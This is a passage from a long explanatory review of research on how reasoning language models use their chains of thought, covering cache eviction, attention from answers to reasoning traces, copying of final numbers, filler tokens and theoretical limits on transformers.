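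On real traces, it didn't matter whether different heads kept different positions. Qwen3-4B scored 87.1% on MATH500 when every head had to keep the same random positions, and 87.4% when each head's positions were drawn separately. With half the space, the scores were 78.8% and 78.9%. Ordinary reasoning therefore survives mostly because of something in the text, or because the model doesn't need much of the text. The spread across heads can help when there is only one statement to draw on, as with the planted fact.

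The random rule failed a harder test, in which the text stated a passcode once and then went through 57 rounds of deletion before the question. By then, each head had about a 3% chance of still holding its copy of a given token. The model never recovered the passcode, and the average log-probability of the right answer was −18.35, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a hundred million.

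| Rule | Passcode recovered |
|---|---|
| R-KV | 83.6% |
| VaSE | 34.4% |
| TriAttention | 1.6% |
| SnapKV | 0.4% |
| Random | 0% |

R-KV probably does well at keeping the passcode because it favours entries whose keys are unlike anything else in the cache, as an isolated passcode's are. Yet R-KV scored lower than the random rule on most of the reasoning tasks, and TriAttention, which almost always lost the passcode, was the strongest competitor. Keeping isolated facts seems to matter little on these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that real traces rarely depend on such facts, but they haven't counted how often this happens.

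Programming may be an exception. TriAttention beat the random rule on LiveCodeBench by 2.3 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.8 points for Qwen3-32B. Wang and colleagues suggest that code often defines a name once and uses it much later. Muennighoff and colleagues saw something similar in experiments that mostly used Qwen3-1.7B. When the prompt was kept, a window of 4,096 tokens was enough for many tasks, but LiveCodeBench needed at least 16,384 to match full attention. In the samples they inspected, the model started to write a function and then reasoned in the code comments, sometimes for thousands of tokens. By the time it returned to the function, the beginning could be outside the window.

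### Does attention show what to keep?

*Hold Onto That Thought* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about selection. Liu and colleagues tested five eviction methods on eight sets of questions, using four reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and one model without reasoning training. For the reasoning models, the two best methods were H2O, which keeps the tokens with the highest total attention so far, and a version of SnapKV that the team adapted to work throughout generation. They concluded that it is useful to track which tokens receive a lot of attention.

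These are the MATH500 results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored 46% with the full cache:

| Method | 128 entries | 256 entries | 384 entries | 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV, adapted | 42% | 44% | 41% | 41% |
| H2O | 20% | 31% | 36% | 36% |
| StreamingLLM | 3% | 9% | 21% | 29% |
| R-KV | 3% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues argue that results like these mostly reflect whether a method happens to keep the prompt. This is a good explanation for the gap between H2O and StreamingLLM. H2O adds up the attention each token receives, which favors the question's tokens because they have been in the cache since the start. StreamingLLM is designed to drop all but the first few of them.

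Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained for reasoning, also fits this explanation. It writes shorter answers, so the question stays within the window for longer. With 512 entries, StreamingLLM lowered its GSM8K score from 88% with the full cache to 87%. The score of the reasoning model built on a similar Llama network fell from 70% to 56%.

But the prompt can't explain everything in the table. SnapKV is the best method here, yet it was the one that lost most of the prompt in Wang and colleagues' experiments. R-KV barely works here, but it scored between 81% and 91% on the same benchmark in their experiments. The two groups evidently ran different versions or settings of these methods. The adapted SnapKV also did as well with 128 entries as with 512, which is odd because changing the limit should make more difference if it really constrains the model.

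Liu and colleagues also used smaller caches, with at most 512 entries, while Wang and colleagues used between 1,024 and 4,096 for their main results. A 93-token question takes up much of a very small cache, and choosing the remaining entries well could matter more there. Wang and colleagues also left H2O, the simplest method based on accumulated attention, out of their comparison.

Their evidence is still better on whether attention scores add anything once the question is protected, because they compared the methods with the same protection for each. Under that protection, none of the 27 results for SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE was higher than the corresponding result for the random rule. This doesn't show that attention is unrelated to what the model uses, because the model may be able to manage with so many different subsets of its reasoning that choosing the best one gains very little.

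### Giving each step only what it depends on

*Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) uses the structure of the argument to decide which earlier text the model can see, whereas eviction ignores that structure. Its method, CausalCoT, breaks a problem into small sub-questions and records which of them depend on which others. The model then answers each sub-question in a separate context that contains only the results that sub-question directly depends on.

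In the apple problem, the first sub-question would be how many apples a cafeteria has left after using 20 of its 23. The second would be how many it has after buying 6 more, and the context for that question would contain the 3 from the first answer but not the 23 or the 20. If someone changes the 3 to a 5, a model working in the separate context has to answer 11, while a model with the whole text in its cache could look up the 23 and the 20 again and still answer 9.

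Gjoreski set out to prevent that second possibility. When every step can attend to the full context, a model may get its answer straight from the question and write steps that only look like a derivation. CausalCoT made the answers more sensitive to changes in the intermediate steps, by 12 percentage points on average and up to 21 over the strongest alternative, while accuracy stayed competitive.

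The design makes some increase inevitable, since a model that can see only the previous result has little else to use. It is more informative that accuracy held up. For the problems he tested, the model could evidently do without the wider context, as long as someone had worked out the dependencies and given it the right results.

Separate contexts also remove information that eviction can leave behind. After eviction, the vectors of a surviving "3" may still contain information about the 23 and the 20. In a new context, the network processes the "3" from scratch, so only the words carry over. If accuracy holds up here too, the written results contain enough information for the later steps. This doesn't show that ordinary chains of thought work the same way, because a model with full access can use either the words or the extra information in the vectors.

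### Models that can't look everything up

Some models have limits of this kind built in. In sliding-window attention, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues applied a plain sliding window to Qwen3-1.7B on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, accuracy soon stopped improving as the model reasoned for longer. Once the window had moved past the prompt, the model no longer had access to the problem it was solving. Their alternative, Prefix Sliding, lets each token attend to the prompt as well as to recent tokens.

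Without further training, Prefix Sliding matched the performance of full attention at about three times the speed. Muennighoff and colleagues say that the method does better within a given time because it generates more tokens, and that each token is no better than one generated with full attention.

The paper also compares Prefix Sliding with two methods that process some text again. Once the model has written 4,096 tokens, the first method deletes everything except the prompt and the last 256 tokens, then runs those 256 through the network again. Their new vectors contain no information from the deleted text. In the second method, the model writes a summary of up to 256 tokens and continues from the prompt and the summary. Prefix Sliding gave better results for the time spent than either method. But it also kept up to 4,096 recent tokens while the others restarted from 256, so the comparison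 doesn't show that its advantage came from keeping vectors that contain information from deleted text.

Models that use sliding windows usually combine them with full attention. In gpt-oss, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in 2025, windowed layers alternate with layers that can attend to the entire text. Some layers can therefore still attend to the question however long the reasoning gets. Wang and colleagues haven't tested their random rule on such models.

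Sparse attention is less drastic because the model keeps the whole cache, though it attends to only a selection of entries for each new token. An entry left out at one step can be selected at the next, so a poor choice doesn't lose the entry permanently, but the cache keeps growing.

Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV depart furthest from storing vectors for every token. They maintain a single internal state of fixed size and update it with each new token. Such a model has no separate entry for "Dallas" to look up, so any information it uses later must already be in the state, mixed with everything else.

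A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so if there are more possible texts than that, at least two lead to the same state, and the model can't reproduce both. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) developed this counting argument into a formal comparison with transformers, and found that transformers were also better in practice at copying text and retrieving information from it.

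For a recurrent model, going back to a text means processing it again. In *Just Read Twice* (2024), Simran Arora and colleagues repeated the text in the prompt and found that recurrent models answered questions about it better. On the first pass, the model's state has to keep some information and drop the rest before the model has processed what will show which parts matter, but by the second pass the state already reflects what is coming. Transformers also benefit from repeated prompts, even though they can look up the first copy at any point. A recurrent model's second pass is probably the closest a language model comes to rereading a page as a person does.

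### What stays in reach after a reply

Even a model with full attention can lose access to its reasoning when a turn ends. In OpenAI's example of a conversation, only the questions and answers carry over to the next turn. Other services, and other settings of the same service, may keep the reasoning.

If a service drops the reasoning, the stored vectors for the old answer no longer apply, so the service has to process the answer again without the reasoning. When a user then asks how the model arrived at its answer, the model cannot access the steps it wrote, either directly or through the vectors of later tokens. It can only work out an explanation from the question and the answer, much as another model could if given the same conversation.

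Long tasks can cause a similar loss within a single turn. Muennighoff and colleagues note that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary when the context fills up. Afterward, the model can look up a detail from its earlier reasoning only if the summary contains it. Restating therefore becomes a deliberate step, and the model has to select what to write down before it is clear which details later steps will require.

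## What does the model draw on when it writes its answer?

The model writes its answer with the whole reasoning trace still in its cache, even if the service discards the trace afterward. In most reasoning models, a marker ends the trace, and a short worked solution for the user follows.

Having the reasoning trace helps models answer correctly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B) with and without reasoning. To skip the reasoning, they filled in a sentence saying the thinking was finished. On MATH-500, reasoning raised accuracy by about 10% in the distilled models and about 5% in the full DeepSeek-R1. The comparison doesn't show which parts of the trace the answer depends on.

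### Attention from the answer to the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues took 100 MATH-500 responses from each distilled model and averaged the attention weights of the answer tokens over all layers and heads. Answer tokens attended most to other answer tokens, but also substantially to the reasoning. They attended relatively little to the question, perhaps because it was short and far from the answer.

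The ten heads that attended most to the reasoning were mostly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 in Llama-8B. Zhang and colleagues call these reasoning-focus heads. Some heads in early layers also had high totals, but they spread their attention almost evenly over earlier punctuation and prepositions, so a long trace received a lot of attention simply because of its length.

In plots of individual reasoning-focus heads, attention typically started at the beginning of the reasoning trace and moved forward as the model wrote its answer, forming a diagonal line. The line often ended near a "wait" or an "alternatively", where the model had reached a solution and was starting to check it. Some plots had several parallel lines, probably because the model had solved the problem more than once in the trace and the head attended to corresponding steps in each attempt.

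Few of these heads were among the top induction or retrieval heads. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, but rewording the trace would require a looser kind of matching anyway.

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to check whether the answer depends on the trace. They paired questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" with the same question about a hexagon. Because the two traces differed, the researchers padded them to the same length and gave them matching final phrases. Then they took the vector of the token that stated the answer at the end of the reasoning in one run and copied it into the other run.

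The effect reached about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch to the other answer). It faded in later layers, while patching the last tokens before the final answer began to have an effect. The information therefore seems to move in the middle layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are.

This is good evidence that the answer draws on the trace. But the patched token already contains the conclusion, so the experiment doesn't show that the model also uses the steps that led to it.

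### The attention centroid

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, measured the forward movement with the attention centroid, the average position in the trace that an answer token attends to:

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{j}{T}\,p_{ij}$$

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and p_ij is the share of attention that answer token i gives to reasoning token j. The shares add up to one over the reasoning tokens alone, so they exclude attention to the question and to the answer itself.

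Suppose a trace has three tokens, at positions 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the model writes three answer tokens:

| Answer token | Share to reasoning token 1 | Share to reasoning token 2 | Share to reasoning token 3 | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

For the first answer token, the centroid is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. It moves forward as the answer continues. Because the centroid is an average, it may not show where attention goes. An answer token that split its attention equally between the first and third reasoning tokens would have a centroid of 0.67, which is the position of the second token, even though the second received no attention.

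Chen and colleagues studied the Llama-8B and Qwen-7B distillations and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On GSM8K, maps averaged over 100 correct solutions per model showed a soft diagonal. While answering, the models also kept drawing on a few key passages, such as plans, conclusions and the conditions of the problem. On the harder MATH500 problems, the diagonal was broader and less regular.

Three annotators then looked for this pattern, meaning forward movement together with attention to key passages, in 200 GSM8K solutions from the Llama-8B distillation. They disagreed about three and sorted the rest as follows:

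| | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 159 | 12 |
| Wrong solutions | 3 | 23 |

98% of the solutions with the pattern were correct, compared with 34% of those without it. In a second sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the pattern appeared in 48 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones.

### Understanding or retelling?

Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of internal certainty, meaning that the model has committed to one solution and is gathering the evidence for it. A simpler explanation is that the answer to a word problem usually repeats the steps of the trace in order. A head that fetches whichever step the model is restating will therefore move forward through the trace, whether or not the steps are right.

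The link between the pattern and correctness could also come from the trace. An easy problem tends to produce a short, orderly trace that is easy to retell and usually right. A hard problem may produce a wrong answer and a trace with several conflicting attempts and no single order to follow. The pattern would then accompany correct answers without helping to produce them. Three wrong solutions also showed the pattern, which suggests that a model can retell a mistaken solution in good order.

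In one unusual failure, the trace ended with the right answer but the model got the problem wrong. Grady gives Gage 8 red and 5 blue cubes, and the problem says that Gage "had" 10 red and 12 blue. The trace alternates between treating 10 and 12 as the numbers before the gift, which gives a total of 35, and after it, which gives 22. It concludes with 35, but the answer section treats 10 and 12 as the numbers after the gift. Attention was scattered across the trace, and its centroid moved back and forth within one region. The model may have failed to find the conclusion, or it may have drawn on one of the many passages supporting 22.

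Steering, which adds a vector to the network's activity while the model writes, tests more directly whether the pattern helps. To make the vector, Chen and colleagues averaged the activity for correct solutions, excluding those with the weakest pattern, and subtracted the average for wrong solutions, excluding those with the strongest pattern.

The largest gain on the three main benchmarks was 2.6 percentage points, from 85.8% to 88.4% for the Llama-8B distillation on GSM8K. But steering with a vector made from randomly chosen correct and wrong solutions already reached 87.5%. Across the three benchmarks, the new method improved on ordinary steering by only 0.6 to 1.4 points. The method also used separate vectors for the reasoning and the answer, which may explain part of that improvement. The gain on the AIME competitions was larger, at 6.6 points, but this amounts to four more problems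 solved.

Steering the model only while it writes its answer isolates the stage at which it uses its finished trace. This raised the Llama-8B score from 85.8% to 86.6%, about 11 more problems out of roughly 1,300, which could be random variation. Chen and colleagues point out that better reading can't help much when the trace is wrong. Even a larger gain would be hard to interpret, because the vector also reflects every other difference between correct and wrong solutions.

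A better test would give the model orderly traces that end in a wrong answer and disorderly ones that end in the right answer. If the pattern followed the order of the trace whether or not the answer was right, that would suggest the model is retelling the trace.

### Heads that favour essential steps

Retelling a long trace still requires some selection, because the final solution usually leaves out dead ends and repeated checks. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that reflect this selection in the 1.5B and 7B Qwen distillations, using 300 questions that the smaller model nearly always answered correctly. They had three large language models label each step in a trace as essential or redundant, and kept only the unanimous labels.

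For each head, Nie and colleagues scored a step by dividing the total attention it received from the answer by the number of tokens in the step. They then compared every essential step with every redundant step from the same trace and counted how often the essential one scored higher. For example, if the essential steps score 0.5 and 0.2 and the redundant ones 0.3 and 0.1, the head ranks three of the four pairs correctly, or 75%.

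Most heads did no better than the 50% that guessing would give. The best head reached 95% in the 1.5B model and 96% in the 7B model. The high-scoring "key-focus heads" were mostly in the middle and later layers.

The essential steps are probably also the ones that the answer restates, so a head that fetches the step being restated would score well on this measure. The result therefore shows that some heads follow a selected path through the trace, but not how the model selects that path. The trace may already indicate the path, for example if the model rejects one attempt in it before starting another.

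Nie and colleagues also checked whether the high-scoring steps mattered for the answer. They took traces that had reached correct answers on AIME 2024, a much harder set of problems. They then removed 30% of the steps and had the model write a solution from the rest. Removing the highest-scoring steps lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, while removing the lowest-scoring ones had little effect. This is better evidence than the attention scores alone. However, the highest-scoring steps may include the one that states the final answer, and losing that step could account for part of the drop.

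The ATTNPO training method uses attention scores to discourage redundant steps. In the 1.5B model, it cut the average length from 8,005 to 3,114 tokens across six maths benchmarks and raised accuracy from 54.5% to 61.8%. Training with a plain length penalty reached 62.2% with 4,046 tokens, so the attention scores seem to have made the reasoning shorter but not more accurate.

### Copying the last number

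A model that only has to produce a final number can copy the trace's conclusion without going through the rest of the trace. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) found that very small models mostly do this. Its main experiments tested three models without special reasoning training, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, on GSM8K problems that each model could solve.

Liu gave the model a chain of thought followed by a marker for the final answer, so the model had to write only the answer. The table shows how accuracy changed when the numbers in the chain were altered or missing (the sets of problems differ slightly between rows).

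| Chain of thought | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, right answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right intermediate numbers, wrong answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Gemma did worse throughout because it handled the format poorly. For Qwen and Llama, wrong intermediate numbers made almost no difference as long as the chain still contained the right answer. When the chain gave a wrong answer instead, Qwen copied it 92% of the time and Llama 91%.

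The models sometimes failed to do arithmetic they were capable of. When the chain of thought stopped just before the answer, Qwen still got 39.9% right, and in about three quarters of these problems one more calculation was enough. When the same correct steps were followed by a wrong answer, it got only 7.6% right.

The order of the steps mattered mainly because it determined where the answer appeared. On problems with at least five steps, Liu shuffled the other steps and moved the step containing the answer. Qwen scored 99.2% when that step came last and 61.4% when it came first. Llama scored 96.3% and 66.7%.

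Position is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Liu left the right answer in place and added a wrong number after it. Qwen copied the wrong number 89% of the time when the text presented it as the answer, 45% when it stood alone and 21% when it followed the word "Note". Llama's rates were 88%, 26% and 34%. The models evidently also respond to whether the text presents a number as the answer. This is less strange than copying any final number, since a person given a page of working that ends with "the answer is 12" might also write 12 without checking.

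When the models wrote their own reasoning, the final answer matched the last number in it 96% to 97% of the time. The match was almost as common among wrong answers, which Liu takes as further evidence of copying. But a model that makes a mistake in its reasoning and then reports the result would produce the same match, so the experiments with altered numbers are more convincing.

The earlier steps can still be useful when the model copies the conclusion. In the apple problem, writing out the two calculations may be how the model gets to 9. Once it has written the 9, it only has to copy it. Liu's claim covers only how the model gets from a finished chain to an answer, not how it produces the steps.

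### Attention to content or to position

Attention heads may attend to the reasoning because of its content or its position. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. They first measured attention from the final answer token in the 1.5B Qwen distillation on 15 GSM8K problems. On average, 29% of that attention went to the reasoning and 71% to the question.

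This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that the same model attended more to the reasoning than to the question. The two studies used different problems, and one measured a single token while the other averaged over the whole answer. They also seem to have divided the text differently. Zhang and colleagues counted the first token separately because it is an attention sink, but the shares of 29% and 71% add up to 100%, so the question's share probably includes the sink. If so, it is a poor measure of how much the model used the question.

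For their shuffled-trace control, Basu and Chakraborty compared attention to the real reasoning with attention to the same sentences in random order. If heads attend to the reasoning only because of its position, shuffling should make no difference. They treated a gap of at least 7 percentage points as a sign of attention to content. These are the gaps across five tasks, with 50 examples each:

| Model | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
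|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 points | 15 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 points | 19 points |

The two larger models passed the threshold on four of the five tasks, and the smallest never did. The paper measures the gaps as differences in "attention drop", a term it doesn't define clearly, so it is hard to judge how large they are.

The control also can't fully separate content from position, because shuffling leaves each sentence intact. A head that attends to the sentence stating the answer could do so wherever that sentence appears in the trace, so the total attention to the reasoning might not change. A small gap in attention between the original and shuffled traces is therefore compatible with attention to content, and a large one could mean that the head responds to the order of the sentences.

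Qwen3-0.6B's gap on GSM8K was zero, yet removing a single sentence from its reasoning changed the answer in 55% of cases. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model uses the position of its reasoning text but not the content. It seems more likely that the content matters and the attention measure misses it. Replacing the reasoning with a trace of the same length from a different problem would test this more clearly.

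Basu and Chakraborty also describe the 29% as largely positional, but didn't run the shuffled control on the 1.5B model that produced this figure. The closest model they tested this way, the 7B Qwen distillation, mostly showed gaps that they classify as attention to content.

### Model size, task and trace length

Larger models copy a wrong number at the end of the chain less often. When the right answer was still in the chain, Qwen2.5-7B copied the wrong one only 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B copied it 4.5% to 32% of the time, depending on the kind of wrong number. The smaller Qwen and Llama models copied it 87% to 95% of the time. Size isn't the only factor, because Gemma-2-2B is also small but copied it only 12% to 19% of the time on the problems where it could handle the format.

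The larger models still depended heavily on finding the right answer in the chain. But wrong intermediate numbers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with less than one point for the 1B model. The 8B model evidently used the steps as well as the conclusion, although Liu tested only two models of this size and calls the comparison preliminary.

Reasoning training doesn't remove the tendency to copy. The 1.5B Qwen distillation copied a wrong final number 71% of the time. In the same model, Zhang and colleagues found attention heads that follow the trace, and Nie and colleagues found heads that favour essential steps.

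These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of answers. Liu had the models write a single number, for which the conclusion of the trace is enough. The attention studies looked at worked solutions, where each line has a counterpart in the trace. A model can go through the trace to write those lines and still copy the final number from the trace's conclusion, or it could even copy it from the previous line of its own answer.

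The effect of shuffling the reasoning steps also depends on the type of problem. Liu tested the small Qwen and Llama models on logic puzzles with three options, where the answer is a letter, so there is no final number to copy. Shuffling the steps lowered Qwen's accuracy from 89.5% to 39.5%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Llama's from 43.1% to 9.2%. On GSM8K, the models kept most of the benefit of their reasoning after shuffling. The lack of a number to copy may explain the difference, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

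The effect of trace length is harder to judge. School arithmetic usually takes a few lines and produces one candidate answer, so copying the last number usually works. A trace of several thousand tokens may propose and reject several answers, as in the problem with the cubes, and the model then has to find the one it settled on. This could explain the less regular diagonals on MATH500, but those problems were harder as well as longer. Adding irrelevant checks to the same trace would show whether length alone makes the conclusion harder to find.

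## Can reasoning tokens help without their content being read?

A model that copies its answer from the end of its reasoning still has to work out that answer first. Writing tokens could help in two ways. Each extra token adds a column to the grid, which gives the network more room to compute things in parallel. A token that the model chooses can also carry a result back to the first layer, as the "3" does in the apple problem. This allows a longer sequence of steps in which each needs the result of the one before.

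Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, offer only the first kind of help. They add columns whose vectors can hold useful results. But the dots are the same for every question, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. If a model does better with dots in place of its reasoning, it didn't need the words for that improvement.

### A ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the second. Someone swaps pairs of cups, and the model has to say where the ball ends up.

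| Swap | Positions swapped | Ball before | Ball after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 and 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, each step only requires it to look up the next swap, combine it with the position it just wrote, and write the new position. Iteration heads do much the same in toy models. The model needs more tokens to track a thousand swaps than to track six, but it doesn't need more layers.

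If the model has to answer at once, it must do all the work between its first layer and its last. It can use fewer layers than there are swaps. One layer could work out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, and of 5 and 6, and later layers could combine those results. Six swaps take three rounds and 1,000 swaps take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a network with a fixed number of layers still can't handle sequences beyond some length.

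Putting dots after the question doesn't help with this. The dots give the network more columns in which to combine swaps, but they don't add rounds, because a dot's column, like any other, can use only what lower layers have computed. The longest chain of dependent computations is still as long as the stack of layers.

### What theorists have proved

Theorists have made this precise by asking which problems a transformer can solve as the input gets longer while the number of layers stays the same. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises the main limit, which is that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates may include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs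 are 1. The proof assumes that the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

Tracking the ball under three or four cups is a problem inside TC⁰. With five cups, the problem is outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) therefore uses rearrangements of five objects as its hard case.

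Written steps raise the limit by an amount that depends on the number of steps. The table combines results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and an overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The input has length n.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory of about log n |
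| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one pass over the input, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup problem belongs in the third row, because a machine needs only five states to track the ball. A logarithmic number of steps adds little, so a model may need to write about one step per swap.

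*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives Merrill and Sabharwal's result for r written steps as

$$\mathrm{TIME}(r)\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(r)\subseteq\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(r^2+n^2)$$

TIME(r) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide in about r steps. CoT(r) contains those that a transformer can decide with about r written tokens, and the tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left half means that a transformer can run any r-step program by writing about r tokens. The right half limits what the transformer can compute with those tokens, since an ordinary program can simulate it in roughly r² + n² steps.

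These proofs use an idealised transformer. Its heads split their attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens and give the rest exactly zero, whereas softmax gives every token some weight. It also uses an unusual kind of normalisation, and its precision grows with the logarithm of n + r.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves a similar result without the growing precision. With T written steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates. Each written token can give the output of one gate, which the first layer can then use. Here the embedding length grows with log n, and the theorem allows different weights for each input length because a circuit handles only one. Pfau and colleagues also credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing that a long enough chain of thought takes transformers beyond TC⁰.

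The limits apply to any trained model that meets the assumptions. The positive results are weaker in practice because they prove only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their constructions don't directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The tokens in such a construction also record exactly what the next step needs, while a trained model's sentences may not.

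The theorems are about what happens as inputs grow, so they rule out very little at any particular length. A network with 60 layers could in principle track the ball through a million swaps without writing anything, if it was wide enough and combined the swaps in rounds. If a real model loses track of the ball after 30 swaps, the cause is more likely to be what it learned than its fixed depth.

### A problem that dots can help with

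A transformer with filler tokens stays within TC⁰, even if the number of filler tokens grows as a power of the input length, because they make the corresponding circuit wider but not deeper. Pfau and colleagues asked whether filler tokens, in this case dots, could still help with problems inside TC⁰. They chose 3SUM, in which the model gets a list of small groups of digits and must decide whether any three groups add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum.

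For example, if the list is A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the answer is "true" because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, as do their second digits. The number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length, but a layer of attention only compares tokens in pairs.

With one dot for each pair, the model can check all the pairs at the same time, because no dot's computation depends on another's. In one layer, each dot's column adds up its pair. In the next, it searches the list for a third entry that brings the sum to zero. The final position then checks whether any dot found one.

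Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters on this task. With six groups in the list, it learned the task with or without dots. With twelve groups, it reached 100% accuracy with dots but only 66% without, close to guessing, even though the models without dots trained for five times as long.

The model needed special training to use the dots. Half of its training examples contained a chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order, and the other half had dots instead. A model trained on dots alone was about 71% accurate on lists of 14 groups, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, the model also didn't learn to use dots when the written examples had later steps that depended on the results of earlier ones.

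In most human reasoning, later steps depend on earlier ones, so ordinary text might teach a model little about using filler. Whether filler helps also depends on how often real problems split into parts that a network can work on at the same time.

### Filler in large models

The first tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler tokens. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Reasoning improved its accuracy on seven of them, by up to 15 percentage points. When they replaced the reasoning with ellipses, up to the length of the longest reasoning sample for each question, accuracy was no higher than without reasoning on any of the eight sets and slightly lower on some.

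In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported gains for recent models that had no special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises his results as showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude Opus models benefited. On questions that require three linked facts, counting up to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

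Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that repeating the question also helped in Greenblatt's tests. A second copy lets the network process the question again, but the copy contains no intermediate result chosen by the model, so it doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models without reasoning training, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table shows their accuracy without filler and with the best filler reported for each task.

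| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name that the model first has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences gave smaller gains on the first task. Filler placed before the question didn't help, because the causal mask prevents computation at those positions from using anything in the question.

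Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. The models saw ten worked examples and then had to answer without reasoning, either at once or after counting from 1 to 100. Some of the results were:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
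| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the nested arithmetic problems without filler tokens. If the setting that disables its reasoning worked as intended, its layers can easily perform several dependent operations.

The effect also depended on the kind of filler and the task. Counting as filler had no effect on Qwen3-235B's accuracy on these two tasks, but all 17 kinds of filler improved its accuracy at finding the number of variables in a piece of code. In Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colours lowered accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Filler can therefore change how a model responds, apart from any extra computation.

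The tasks changed along with the models between 2023 and 2025, so the studies don't establish that models learned to use filler in that time. Lanham and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, while the later studies used problems with clear intermediate values. Nobody has shown which part of the newer models' training produced the ability. When Baherwani and colleagues tried to train it into Qwen3-235B, neither imitation nor reinforcement learning gave a benefit from filler that lasted into testing.

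### What happens at the dots

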